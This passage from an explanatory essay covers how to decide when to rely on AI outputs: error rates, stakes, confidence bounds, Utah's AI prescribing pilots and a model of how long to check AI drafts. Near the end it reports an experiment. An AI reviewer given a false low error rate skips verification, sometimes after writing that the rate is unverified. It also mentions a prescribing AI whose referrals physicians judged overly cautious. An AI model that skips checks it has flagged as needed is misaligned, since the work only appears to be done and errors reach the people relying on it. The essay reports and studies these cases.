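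A participant who sees a red signal and has no other information should think red is about 43% likely, because red was the less likely state to begin with. If the costs are equal, she should guess blue. If they are unequal, she should guess red, because red is then the better guess whenever its probability is above 1/3. Her belief is 43% in both cases.

Participants guessed red 16.9% of the time when the costs were equal and 58.8% of the time when they were unequal. If they had calculated perfectly from their own signals, they would have guessed red 0% and about 47% of the time. They evidently didn't calculate perfectly, but the difference in costs is enough to explain the whole increase without any change in belief.

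Efferson and colleagues also tried to trigger a biased belief. In some sessions they described the payments in the red state as rewards and punishments, hoping to activate an evolved tendency to suspect hidden agents. The wording had no detectable effect on the guesses. They accept that people may have this tendency and that the wording may have failed to activate it.

Efferson and colleagues' mathematical model suggests that biased people can still learn. Suppose that warning signs are right 60% of the time, so that in a safe world an unbiased person sees a false warning 40% of the time. If a bias raises this to more than 60%, people in a safe world see more warnings than they would expect in a dangerous one, and they come to believe in the danger whatever they thought at first. If the bias raises it only to 45%, their formula implies that anyone who thinks danger is more than 25% likely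 will, on average, move towards the truth with the next sign. Exaggerated suspicion of an AI might also shrink with experience, but only if people find out which outputs were right, and a patient who refuses the drug and stays well never learns whether she needed it.

### Counting the stakes twice

Suppose the patient does start taking a blood thinner, and the system recommends a change of dose every few weeks. A sound evaluation on patients like her supports an estimate of 1% for its error rate. For her, acting on a wrong recommendation would be 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one, so her reliance threshold is 1/20, or 5%. She should follow the recommendations because the error rate is below that threshold.

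Now suppose she assumes an error rate of 10% because so much is at stake. Her 5% threshold is already strict for the same reason, so she counts the stakes twice and rejects every recommendation. With either adjustment alone she would have accepted them, because an error rate of 1% is below the 5% threshold, and even 10% is well below the 50% threshold of someone who considers both mistakes equally bad.

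Raising her estimate from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds of an error by 11, from 1:99 to 1:9. This affects her choice as much as treating a wrong recommendation as 11 × 19 = 209 times as bad as rejecting a right one, which would lower her threshold to slightly less than 0.5%. If she dreads a bleed that much, she can use 209 as her ratio, leave the error rate at 1%, and still consistently refuse. If 209 seems absurd to her, she should follow the recommendations.

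High stakes are sometimes a sign that errors are more common. Patients in great danger often have unusual medical histories, and a system that is wrong in 1% of all cases might be wrong in 5% of the unusual ones. A patient with such a history should raise her estimate of the chance of error. Someone with an equally unusual history but little to lose should raise it by just as much, because the higher error rate comes from the unusual history.

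Overestimating the AI's error rate can also harm other decisions. Suppose the patient tells a neighbour that the system is wrong 10% of the time. The neighbour has no doctor and would follow the system's advice if its error rate were below 8%. The true rate is 1%, but because he believes her, he rejects advice that would probably have helped him. If she had said only that she wouldn't risk following the advice herself, he could have asked whether his situation was the same as hers.

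Professionals can cause the same problem when they put probabilities into words. Liefgreen, Jenkins and Osman (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, found that in weather warnings from Southeast Asia, the severity of the weather influenced how likely forecasters said it was. If a forecaster calls a severe storm "likely" but would call an equally probable mild one only "possible", listeners who also adjust for severity will count it twice.

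### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner gave the classic argument for letting stakes affect what scientists accept. Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought that people should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, Kaivanto and Kwon (2015) make the related complaint that the 5% significance level, a standard of evidence widely used in science, is fixed and so doesn't vary with the costs that policymakers have to weigh.

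The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't need to accept claims. They can report how probable a claim is and let others decide what to do about it. The stakes would then affect the reliance threshold but not the science. Rudner had anticipated this reply and pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept that the probability is correct.

Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) strengthened Rudner's case by showing that scientists make judgments that risk error long before they reach a conclusion. Her main example was a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. Douglas argued that whoever classifies a borderline slide should consider the consequences of getting it wrong.

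High stakes can affect how evaluators measure an AI system's error rate. Suppose they grade a thousand answers and find 970 clearly right, 10 clearly wrong and 20 debatable. If they count the debatable answers as errors, because overlooking a dangerous answer would be worse than marking a harmless one wrong, they will report an error rate of 3% instead of 1%. This may be responsible, but a patient who sets a strict threshold because the stakes are high, and applies it to the 3%, will unknowingly count part of the stakes twice. The evaluators could prevent this by reporting both figures.

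Rudner and Douglas would let the patient demand stronger evidence before accepting that the system is safe for her, even if the existing evidence would satisfy someone with less to lose. But in their view this would not justify concluding that the system is unsafe, which is a separate claim with its own risks if it is wrong. For example, a health ministry that wrongly declared a chatbot unsafe could leave people in remote villages without any advice.

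### Whether the stakes affect knowledge

Some philosophers hold that a person with more at stake may know less, even with the same evidence, a view called *pragmatic encroachment*. In the best-known example, a driver sees a long queue at the bank on Friday and decides to come back on Saturday, when she has good reason to think it will be open. It seems natural to say that she knows it will be open if missing the deposit would mean only a small fine, but more natural to say that she doesn't know and ought to check if missing it would be disastrous. Keith DeRose, who introduced the example in 1992, took it to show that the word "know" has different standards in different conversations. Jason Stanley argued in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) that the stakes affect knowledge itself.

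In *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* (2009), Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath gave an argument that doesn't depend on what seems natural to say. They held that people can know things that have a small chance of being false, and that people can rely on what they know when deciding what to do. But when a mistake would be disastrous, even a small chance of error can make it unreasonable to rely on a claim. When it does, the person doesn't know the claim is true, though someone with the same evidence and less to lose might.

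Critics most often reject the step from knowing something to relying on it. Jessica Brown describes a surgeon who knows which kidney to remove but should still check the patient's records before operating. If this is right, the driver facing disaster may know that the bank will be open and still have good reason to make sure. Pragmatic encroachment also seems to imply that people can lose knowledge by accepting a large bet, which is hard to believe.

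If Fantl and McGrath are right, the patient may say, "I don't know that this recommendation is correct", even when someone with less to lose could know it on the same evidence. But their argument compares people who face the same chance of error, so it gives her no reason to raise her estimate of that chance from 1% to 10%. It also doesn't settle whether she should take the drug, since people can choose well without knowledge.

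In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) apply pragmatic encroachment to AI. They start from computational reliabilism, the theory that a good record of producing true beliefs can justify relying on a system whose workings nobody can fully check. They argue that its proponents have not explained how good the record must be, and that the required rate of true beliefs should rise with the ethical stakes. In one example, a robot helping police search a suspected bomb laboratory automatically maps the radiation. A mistake on the map could put officers and the public in extreme danger, so Schmidt and Blatt would call the process reliable only if it led to true beliefs at a very high rate.

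Their standard applies to the person and the machine together. The current map detects radiation from solid objects, and an officer who doesn't know this might think a room contaminated by something else is safe. A trained colleague would be more careful with the same map. Using the map could therefore be a reliable process for one officer and an unreliable one for another, even if both faced the same danger.

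This proposal comes closest to letting a wary user call a system unreliable because the stakes are high. But Schmidt and Blatt recognise a separate sense of reliability, how often the system produces correct results, which the stakes don't affect. An officer can say the map isn't reliable enough for deciding whether to enter the laboratory. If the commander takes this to mean the map is often wrong, and then demands extra accuracy because the laboratory is dangerous, the commander has counted the stakes twice.

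## Reasoning when the error rate is unknown

So far, the patient with the irregular heartbeat has had an estimate of the system's error rate. Most people don't have one when they decide whether to rely on an AI, and some conclude that they should refuse until somebody tells them the rate. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what they don't know.

### Known rates, uncertain rates and ambiguity

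If a large evaluation on similar patients found an error rate of 2%, the patient knows her odds about as well as a gambler knows the odds of a die roll. Without such an evaluation, she may still be able to assign a probability to each possible rate, such as an 80% chance that the system errs in 1% of cases and a 20% chance that it errs in 6%. Or she may know only that the rate lies somewhere between 0.5% and 5%, and be unable to say how likely each rate in that range is. This last condition is *ambiguity*, uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

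For a single decision, someone who minimises expected cost can treat a distribution over rates exactly like a known rate. Suppose that the patient's threshold is still 5%, with L = 19 and B = 1. Relying on the system has an expected cost of 0.01 × 19 = 0.19 if its error rate is 1%, and 0.06 × 19 = 1.14 if it is 6%. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

0.8 × 0.19 + 0.2 × 1.14 = 0.38.

The mean of her distribution is 2%, and a known error rate of 2% would give the same expected loss from taking the drug, 0.02 × 19 = 0.38. The expected loss from rejecting the recommendation is 0.98. So she should take the drug, even though she thinks there is a one in five chance that the true rate is above her threshold.

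Not knowing the error rate is therefore not enough to justify refusal. What can justify it is a high mean, and a small chance of something terrible can raise the mean a lot. If she thinks the system probably errs in 1% of cases but has a 10% chance of hiding a fault that makes it wrong half the time for people like her, her mean is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. This is above her threshold, and she should refuse. (The calculation also assumes that a system with a higher error rate doesn't make worse errors. If it does, she has to average the harm and not just the rate.)

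### When the spread of possible rates matters

A patient who suspects a hidden fault and one who knows that the error rate is 5.9% should both refuse today, but they should respond differently to new evidence. Suppose the system recommends a dose every few weeks, and the cardiologist checks the first recommendation and finds it right. If the rate is known to be 5.9%, this doesn't change it. If there is a 10% chance of a hidden fault, one right answer cuts that chance to about 5%, because a faulty system would be right only half the time, and the patient's mean estimate of the error rate falls to 3.6%. After five right answers, that estimate is about 1.2%. So a patient with a wide spread of possible rates has more reason to run a trial than one who is sure of a mediocre rate, provided she can easily find out whether the outputs were right.

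The spread of possible error rates also matters to anyone who uses one system many times. If a health service uses the same AI to make one recommendation to each of a million patients, and the error rate is known to be 2%, it should expect about 20,000 wrong recommendations. If there is instead an 80% chance that the rate is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 6%, the average is still 20,000, but the actual number will be about 10,000 or about 60,000. If its hospitals could cope with 20,000 wrong recommendations but would be overwhelmed by 60,000, the health service has a reason for caution that no single patient has. Relying on ten thousand doctors whose individual error rates were just as uncertain would be less risky, because the doctors with low error rates would roughly offset those with high ones.

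If someone relies on the system alone a hundred times, the chance of five or more errors is about 5% with the known error rate and about 15% with the uncertain one. The higher chance should worry her only if several errors together do more harm than they would separately.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose somebody checks n outputs and finds no errors. If the error rate were p, the probability of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%, which is

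p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If n checked outputs contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3 divided by n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Any higher rate would have produced at least one error in a sample of that size more than 95% of the time.

| Outputs checked, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
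| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 1%, someone has to check about 300 outputs and find no errors. For a rate below 0.1%, they have to check about 3,000. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses this calculation to ask when a worker may stop checking an AI's drafts. In one example, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective, which takes 352 drafts without a defect to establish. A record with one error still puts an upper bound on the rate. After one error in 100 outputs, the bound is 4.7%, compared with 3% after none.

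The bound is the highest error rate that the record leaves plausible, but people who are wary of AI sometimes treat it as the error rate itself. A system with 100 clean outputs could well have a rate of 0.1%, and the bound is 3% only because the test was too short to rule out rates up to that level. Someone who began by considering every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, a very pessimistic assumption for a product on sale, would have a mean estimate of 1/102, or just under 1%, after those 100 outputs. For a single decision, she should compare that estimate with her threshold.

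The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, the upper bound on the error rate after 100 apparently clean outputs is about 6%.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physician review loosens in three stages. The state's authorization gives little information about the error rate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants the company temporary relief from some of the usual rules and specifies that this is not an endorsement.

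The task is narrow. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system serves adults, does not cover severe acne or offer oral drugs, and can choose only from preapproved treatments. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the company's plan for the stages. Two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which includes up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a human. (ASCO AI in Oncology gives a slightly different schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.)

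If physicians found nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 3% when the system started prescribing without prior approval. After 500 such prescriptions, it would be about 0.6%. But to advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Five disagreements in 100 prescriptions would meet the agreement requirement but leave an upper bound of about 10% on the disagreement rate.

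The condition about serious adverse events is stricter but less informative, because such events should be very rare with acne creams. If the system seriously harmed one patient in a thousand, there would still be a 90% chance of no serious harm among the first 100 patients, and a 61% chance of none among the first 500. The last stage would add evidence slowly, because at a 10% sample, 3,000 patients have to pass through the system before physicians have reviewed another 300 routine cases.

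None of this makes the pilot reckless, because a poor acne cream usually causes only sore skin and some wasted weeks. A bound of 3% would be alarming for a drug that can cause a fatal bleed. But a patient with a reliance threshold of 20% could accept an acne prescription after the first stage even if she took the bound of 10% as her estimate.

Disagreement with a physician is also not the same as error. In a separate Utah pilot, a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. A second physician looked at cases where the first wanted more information, and in 97% of all cases at least one of them considered the renewal appropriate. Counting disagreements as errors would give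 an error rate of 9% by the first measure and 3% by the second. But according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, in the 9% the physician wanted something further, such as a confirming lab result, which is not quite a finding that the AI was wrong. Slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* also report that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, so a human prescriber would presumably have drawn a similar number of objections.

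A safety record also needs to include the number of cases it covers. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that no serious safety incidents had been reported, but it doesn't give the number of renewals. The upper bound on the rate of serious incidents would be 9.5% if there were 30 renewals and 0.1% if there were 3,000.

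### Two verdicts on one record

A *prior* is what someone believes about the error rate before seeing the record. A convenient way to express one is as an imaginary record of e errors in m outputs, where a larger m means a firmer belief. After n real outputs without an error, the estimate becomes e/(m + n). (In technical terms, this is the mean of a beta distribution.)

Two hypothetical Utah residents with acne, an optimist and a sceptic, both have a reliance threshold of 1%. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's medical adviser as saying that it tested over 10,000 cases beforehand. The optimist believes these claims, assumes that about three quarters of the disagreements were differences of opinion,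 and starts from one error in 100. The sceptic notes that the company reported its own results, and suspects that people at home will take worse photographs and leave things out of the questionnaire, so he starts from two errors in 20.

| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the pilot | 1/100 = 1% | 2/20 = 10% |
| After 100 clean prescriptions | 1/200 = 0.5% | 2/120 = 1.7% |
| After 500 clean prescriptions | 1/600 = 0.2% | 2/520 = 0.4% |

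After the first 100 prescriptions, the optimist should accept the next one and the sceptic should refuse it, even though they have the same threshold and have seen the same record. Neither has made a mistake. The sceptic's estimate falls below 1% once he has seen more than 180 clean prescriptions, and by the 500th their estimates differ too little to affect the choice.

A refusal isn't rational just because some prior would justify it. Suppose a third resident starts from 100 errors in 1,000. He has the same initial estimate as the sceptic, but after 500 clean prescriptions he still puts the error rate at 6.7%. To hold a prior that strong, he should have evidence worth about a thousand observations, such as a long bad record from a very similar system. A general dislike of AI isn't such evidence. A useful test of a prior is whether the person can name, in advance, a record that would change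 the decision, as the sceptic can.

### Ellsberg's urns

The patient might reply that she has no prior and could only invent one. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which many people seem to reason without one. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. A person chooses an urn, draws a ball and wins $100 if it is red. Most people choose the urn with the known mixture, and they choose it again when the prize is for drawing a black ball.

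No single set of beliefs explains both choices. Preferring the known urn when betting on red suggests that the person thinks the other urn is less than half red, but preferring it for black too suggests that they think the other urn is less than half black, and both can't be true. The preference must come from an aversion to ambiguity. Ellsberg found that some people kept this preference even after seeing that it conflicted with the standard theory of rational choice.

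A similar test can show whether a patient who prefers the cardiologist is pessimistic about the AI or averse to ambiguity. She chooses between a bet that pays $100 if the cardiologist is wrong about a case and one that pays $100 if the AI is wrong. If she thinks the AI is more likely to be wrong, she should bet on the AI's mistake. If she prefers to bet on the cardiologist both when the bet is on being right and when it is on being wrong, because she has a better idea of how often doctors err, then she dislikes the unknown odds and has no particular belief that the AI is worse.

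### Choosing by the worst plausible rate

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this attitude into a rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). A person who follows it works out how well each option would do on average under every probability distribution she finds plausible, then picks the option whose worst average is best. The rule explains the choices in Ellsberg's problem. If the unknown urn might be anywhere from 40% to 60% red, the worst-case chance of winning is 40% for a bet on either red or black, compared with 50% for the same bets on the known urn.

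Suppose that mistakes by the AI and the cardiologist would be equally harmful, and that the two options are otherwise equivalent. Under the rule, the patient should then choose whichever has the lower worst plausible error rate. If the AI's rate is between 0.5% and 5% and the cardiologist's is known to be 1%, she should choose the cardiologist, because 5% is higher than 1%, even if she strongly suspects that the AI is better. If she instead minimised expected harm, and gave a 95% chance to the AI's rate being 0.5% and a 5% chance to its being 5%, the AI's mean error rate would be about 0.7% and she would choose the AI.

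Now suppose the cardiologist's error rate is also unknown but lies between 3% and 8%. The worst cases are 5% for the AI and 8% for the cardiologist, so under the same rule she should rely on the AI, even though the AI's error rate is as ambiguous as before. Aversion to ambiguity supports distrust of AI only when the fallback's error rate is better known and its worst case is no worse than the AI's.

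That condition often fails. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which assesses the Doctronic pilot, looked at how patients ordinarily get their prescriptions renewed. Covering clinicians often work through a queue of requests with little individual review, and precise national data on how much review they do are limited. Most states let pharmacists refill some prescriptions from the dispensing history alone when they can't reach the prescriber. The real alternative to the AI is therefore closer to Ellsberg's unknown urn than to the careful doctor with a known record whom patients may imagine. Still, the office didn't consider ordinary and AI renewals equally safe. A pharmacist who talks to a patient in person, and perhaps remembers her, may notice things that a text conversation with an AI would miss.

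### The case against the worst-case rule

The rule depends only on the upper end of the range, so where a person sets that end can decide the outcome. If a cardiologist has a known error rate of 1%, the rule favors an AI with a range of 0.5% to 0.9% but favors the cardiologist over an AI with a range of 0.5% to 1.1%. Few people could justify choosing one of those ranges over the other. A patient who refuses to rule out an error rate of 50% for anything new will reject every new system, however good its early record, until she changes her mind about what is plausible.

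Howard Raiffa made a different objection soon after Ellsberg's paper appeared. Someone facing the unknown urn can toss a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black. Whatever the mixture, the chance of winning is then exactly 50%, the same as with the known urn, so there is no reason to pay extra to avoid the ambiguity. This objection applies to Ellsberg's gamblers but not to the patient, because tossing a coin between following the AI's recommendation and doing the opposite would give her only an even chance of being right, which is far worse than either adviser offers.

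More troublingly, people who follow the rule can have reason to avoid free information, one of several oddities that Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein criticised in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). Suppose the AI is known to err in 4% of all patients and the cardiologist in 3%. Patients come in two equally common genetic types, and the AI does equally well with both. Nobody knows how the cardiologist's errors divide between the types, so the cardiologist's rate could be anything from 0% to 6% for either type, as long as the two average 3%. A patient who doesn't know her type prefers the cardiologist, because 3% is lower than 4%. If she takes a free test that reveals her type, the cardiologist's worst plausible rate for her becomes 6% whatever the result, so under the rule she switches to the AI. She knows before the test that either result will make her abandon the choice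 she now thinks best. A person with a single prior that treated the two types alike would still put the cardiologist's rate at 3% after the test, and would keep the cardiologist.

Defenders of the rule can reply, with some justification, that someone who has no idea where the rate lies between 0.5% and 5% learns nothing by settling on a single prior of 2%. But rejecting an invented prior doesn't commit anyone to looking only at the worst case. A person could weigh the best and worst cases together, as the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in the 1950s. When the cardiologist is known to err 1% of the time, the AI is the better choice only if the patient gives the worst case less than a ninth of the weight, so most cautious people would still choose the cardiologist. When the cardiologist's rate is between 3% and 8%, the AI does better at both ends of the range, so it is the better choice whatever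 the weights. In these two examples, the cardiologist's error rate matters more than which rule the patient follows.

### Whether a single error rate exists

All these methods assume that an error rate exists, even if it is unknown. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that it would make no sense to report a single percentage of true and false outputs for a chatbot. The rate differs between chatbots, so a user can't infer Gemini's rate from ChatGPT's. It also depends on the topic and the wording of the question, and it changes when engineers adjust the system. Magnus thinks that even a user who knew all the technical details couldn't work out from them how likely an answer is to be true.

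This is a good argument against asking how often "AI" or even a particular chatbot is wrong, but it is weaker when the question is about a narrow task. Nolla's system treats one condition, and every patient fills in a questionnaire and takes the same five-angle scan of the face, which removes much of the variation in topic and wording that concerns Magnus. An error rate for that task is about as meaningful as one for a blood test. An error rate is much less useful to someone who types a rambling description of chest pain into a general chatbot, because the evaluation may not have included anything like it.

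Even for a narrow task, a person must choose a *reference class*, the group of cases whose error rate she applies to her own. The patient belongs to several groups: users of the system, women with an irregular heartbeat, and women with an irregular heartbeat and an old stomach ulcer. The system may have a different error rate for each group, and the statistics don't determine which rate she should use. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but narrow classes have few members. Suppose the system makes no errors in an evaluation of 1,000 patients, 30 of whom have had ulcers. The upper bound on the error rate is 0.3% for patients in general and 9.5% for patients who have had ulcers. Depending on which class she uses, a patient who has had an ulcer can honestly describe the same evaluation as excellent or nearly worthless.

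The more ulcers affect the task, the weaker the result for all 1,000 patients is as evidence about her. She can use the whole group to form a prior, widen it according to how much she thinks ulcers matter, and then update on the 30 cases. She should widen it a good deal because the recommendation concerns a drug that causes bleeding. If she differed from the other patients only in being left-handed, she could use the figure for the whole group.

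In the Doctronic pilot, an average error rate could conceal a much higher rate for some drugs. The system can renew about 190 drugs, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. In its memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that the system ask about signs of bleeding before each blood thinner refill and refer patients who report any to a physician. It also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. If, hypothetically, blood thinners made up 2% of renewals, 500 error-free renewals would include about ten for blood thinners, which would give an upper bound of 26% on the error rate for those drugs. The office also acknowledged that nobody knows how people who choose to use the system differ from other patients, which limits what its record shows about anyone else.

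The same problem affects the patient's fallback, her cardiologist, who may be excellent on average but have seen few people with her combination of conditions. If she discounts the AI's record because her case is unusual, she should discount the cardiologist's too, though perhaps by less if the cardiologist has examined her and can ask questions that a form would leave out.

### Evidence about a model that has changed

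Magnus describes chatbots as "moving targets" because their developers may change them between conversations. When a chatbot stops giving an answer that drew public ridicule, it may have improved in general, or the developers may have corrected only that answer. A user can't tell which happened by repeating the original question, but might by asking a few new questions of the same kind.

Developers also change medical systems. After physicians judged that 31% of the cases Doctronic's system had passed to them were overly cautious referrals, the company's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. This might be an improvement, but the tuned system would approve some renewals that the old one would have sent to a physician, and the old system's record can't show how safe those approvals are. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health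 policy and law at Stanford, warned that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after its adoption with less scrutiny than it received at first. The State of Utah says it may assess model drift as part of its long-term oversight.

If Nolla replaced its model after the 300th patient, a clean record at the 500th would cover 300 prescriptions from the old model and 200 from the new one. The new model's record alone would give a bound of 1.5% instead of 0.6%. The right bound is probably in between, because the two models would share much of their design and choose from the same treatments.

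Distrust can go out of date in the same way. Suppose a man tried a chatbot in 2023, found ten errors in 50 answers about his medicines, and stopped using it. Its developer has since replaced the model several times. He now tries it on 45 similar questions that his pharmacist can check, and every answer is right. If he counts the old answers in full, he has seen ten errors in 95, or 10.5%. If he gives each old answer a tenth of the weight of a new one, he has seen the equivalent of one error in 50, or 2%. With a threshold of 5%, he should not rely on the chatbot under the first calculation but should under the second.

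The more a model has changed, the less old evidence about it counts, but users often can't find out how much it has changed. Newer models are usually better on average, so a bad record from 2023 probably overstates today's error rate. But an update can also break something that used to work, as regulators suspect happened with the way Waymo's cars respond to school buses. The man's memory of 2023 was a good reason to distrust that chatbot then, but it is a poor reason to refuse its successor without testing it. Someone who has relied on a system for years without trouble also has reason to test it again after a major update.

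## Checking outputs instead of accepting or rejecting them

If the patient suspects a hidden fault and puts the system's error rate at 5.9%, a threshold of 5% tells her to refuse the blood thinner. But that threshold assumes she must either take the drug or leave it, and she could phone her pharmacist first. On the scale where acting on a wrong recommendation costs 19 and rejecting a right one costs 1, suppose that the call costs 0.1 and that the pharmacist catches 80% of wrong recommendations. If p is the probability of error, her options have these expected costs:

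- Taking the drug: 19p
- Rejecting the recommendation: 1 − p
- Phoning, then taking the drug unless the pharmacist objects: 0.1 + 0.2 × 19p = 0.1 + 3.8p

Phoning has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.7% and 19%. At the caller's estimate of 5.9%, the expected loss is 0.32 for phoning and 0.94 for rejecting. If the pharmacist also objects to one in ten correct recommendations, the range narrows to 1.3% to 17%, which still includes that estimate. The caller's doubts are a good reason to phone, but they would have to be much stronger to justify rejecting the recommendation outright.

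### How much checking is worthwhile

The pharmacist gives one answer, but someone who reads through an AI's draft must also decide how long to keep looking for mistakes. Lijo models this decision with four quantities:

- q is the AI's error rate per draft.
- k is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there.
- R is the time it takes to repair a defect once the worker has found it.
- c is the time the defect costs later if nobody finds it.

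In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so finding a defect saves c − R = 590 minutes. If a draft has a defect, each minute of checking has roughly a one in five chance of finding it. The first minute therefore saves about q × 590/5 minutes on average, which is more than the minute it takes only if

q > k/(c − R) = 5/590 ≈ 0.85%.

A worker whose AI errs less often than this should accept its drafts without checking them. If the AI errs more often, she should check until the chance that a draft still has an undetected defect falls to 0.85%. Lijo treats checking as a random search, so this chance is q·e^(−V/k) after V minutes. Setting it equal to k/(c − R) gives the best checking time:

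V = k ln(q(c − R)/k).

Checking time thus grows with the logarithm of the error rate. A tenfold rise in the error rate, whether from 1% to 10% or from 2% to 20%, adds about 11.5 minutes. The rate of undetected errors stays at 0.85% because the worker checks a less accurate AI for longer. A better AI therefore saves her time but doesn't reduce the errors that reach other people, unless it errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts. Making drafts easier to check would reduce those errors. If a link from each figure to its source cut k from 5 minutes to 1, the rate of undetected errors would fall to 0.17%.

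The model assumes that each draft has at most one important defect, that repairs always work, and that the worker decides in advance how long to check. When Lijo tried other assumptions about how quickly people find defects, the logarithmic rule failed. If the worker instead stops checking at the first defect she finds, the rate of undetected errors falls slightly, from 0.84% to 0.60%, as the AI's error rate rises from 2% to 30%.

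### Trusting too much and too little

Suppose the worker believes that the error rate is q/m, so that she underestimates it by a factor of m. She checks for k ln m fewer minutes, and the rate of undetected errors rises from k/(c − R) to m times that. Each additional undetected error costs c − R minutes, so together they cost (m − 1)k minutes per draft on average. Subtracting the time she saved leaves a net loss of

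k(m − 1 − ln m).

If her estimate of the error rate is ten times too low, she loses 5 × (10 − 1 − 2.3), or about 33.5 minutes per task. If it is ten times too high, m is 1/10 and she loses about 7 minutes, because she spends an extra 11.5 minutes checking but loses 4.5 fewer minutes to errors. Lijo advises anyone who has to misjudge an AI to "be wrong in the paranoid direction".

This advice suits AI systems that err fairly often. The loss of 33.5 minutes applies only if the true error rate is above about 8.5%, because otherwise a worker who underestimates it tenfold doesn't check at all, and her loss can't exceed the cost of letting every defect through. Lijo's formulas give these results for the same example:

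| True error rate | Best checking time | Loss if believed ten times too low | Loss if believed ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | None | 6.4 minutes |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 33.5 minutes | 7.0 minutes |

Below an error rate of about 3%, tenfold distrust is the more expensive mistake.

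The comparison also leaves out the loss from refusing to use the AI, because even the most distrustful worker in the model uses it and only checks for too long. Lijo describes a one-page financial brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. Suppose giving the AI its instructions and waiting for a draft takes 6 minutes, and the AI makes errors in 10% of drafts. With the best amount of checking, the whole job comes to about 24 minutes, including repairs and the later consequences of errors the worker misses. A worker who writes the brief by hand instead loses 66 minutes, even if she makes no mistakes. This is about nine times the loss from checking too much and twice the loss from checking too little.

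Distrust can also lead a worker to refuse the AI's help. If the brief took 40 minutes by hand, a worker who thought every draft was wrong would expect the job to take 45 minutes in total with the AI, so she would write it herself and lose 16 minutes instead of 7. If it took only 20 minutes by hand, she would be right to refuse whatever she believed about the drafts.

### An AI as the reviewer

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed financial briefs drafted by a smaller model. Each brief had nine figures, and Lijo had put one wrong figure into some of them. The reviewer could look up the figures one at a time in the companies' accounts. Its instructions set each lookup at 3 minutes and each missed error at 600 minutes. Looking up all nine figures therefore came to 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts had an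 error.

The reviewer checked more when Lijo told it that the error rate was higher, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either every figure or none, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase in checking. At a stated error rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three quarters of the reviews, and from 10% upwards it always checked every figure.

In another test, 30% of the drafts had an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it caught every error. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the time values in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but led to 135 minutes of later harm. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

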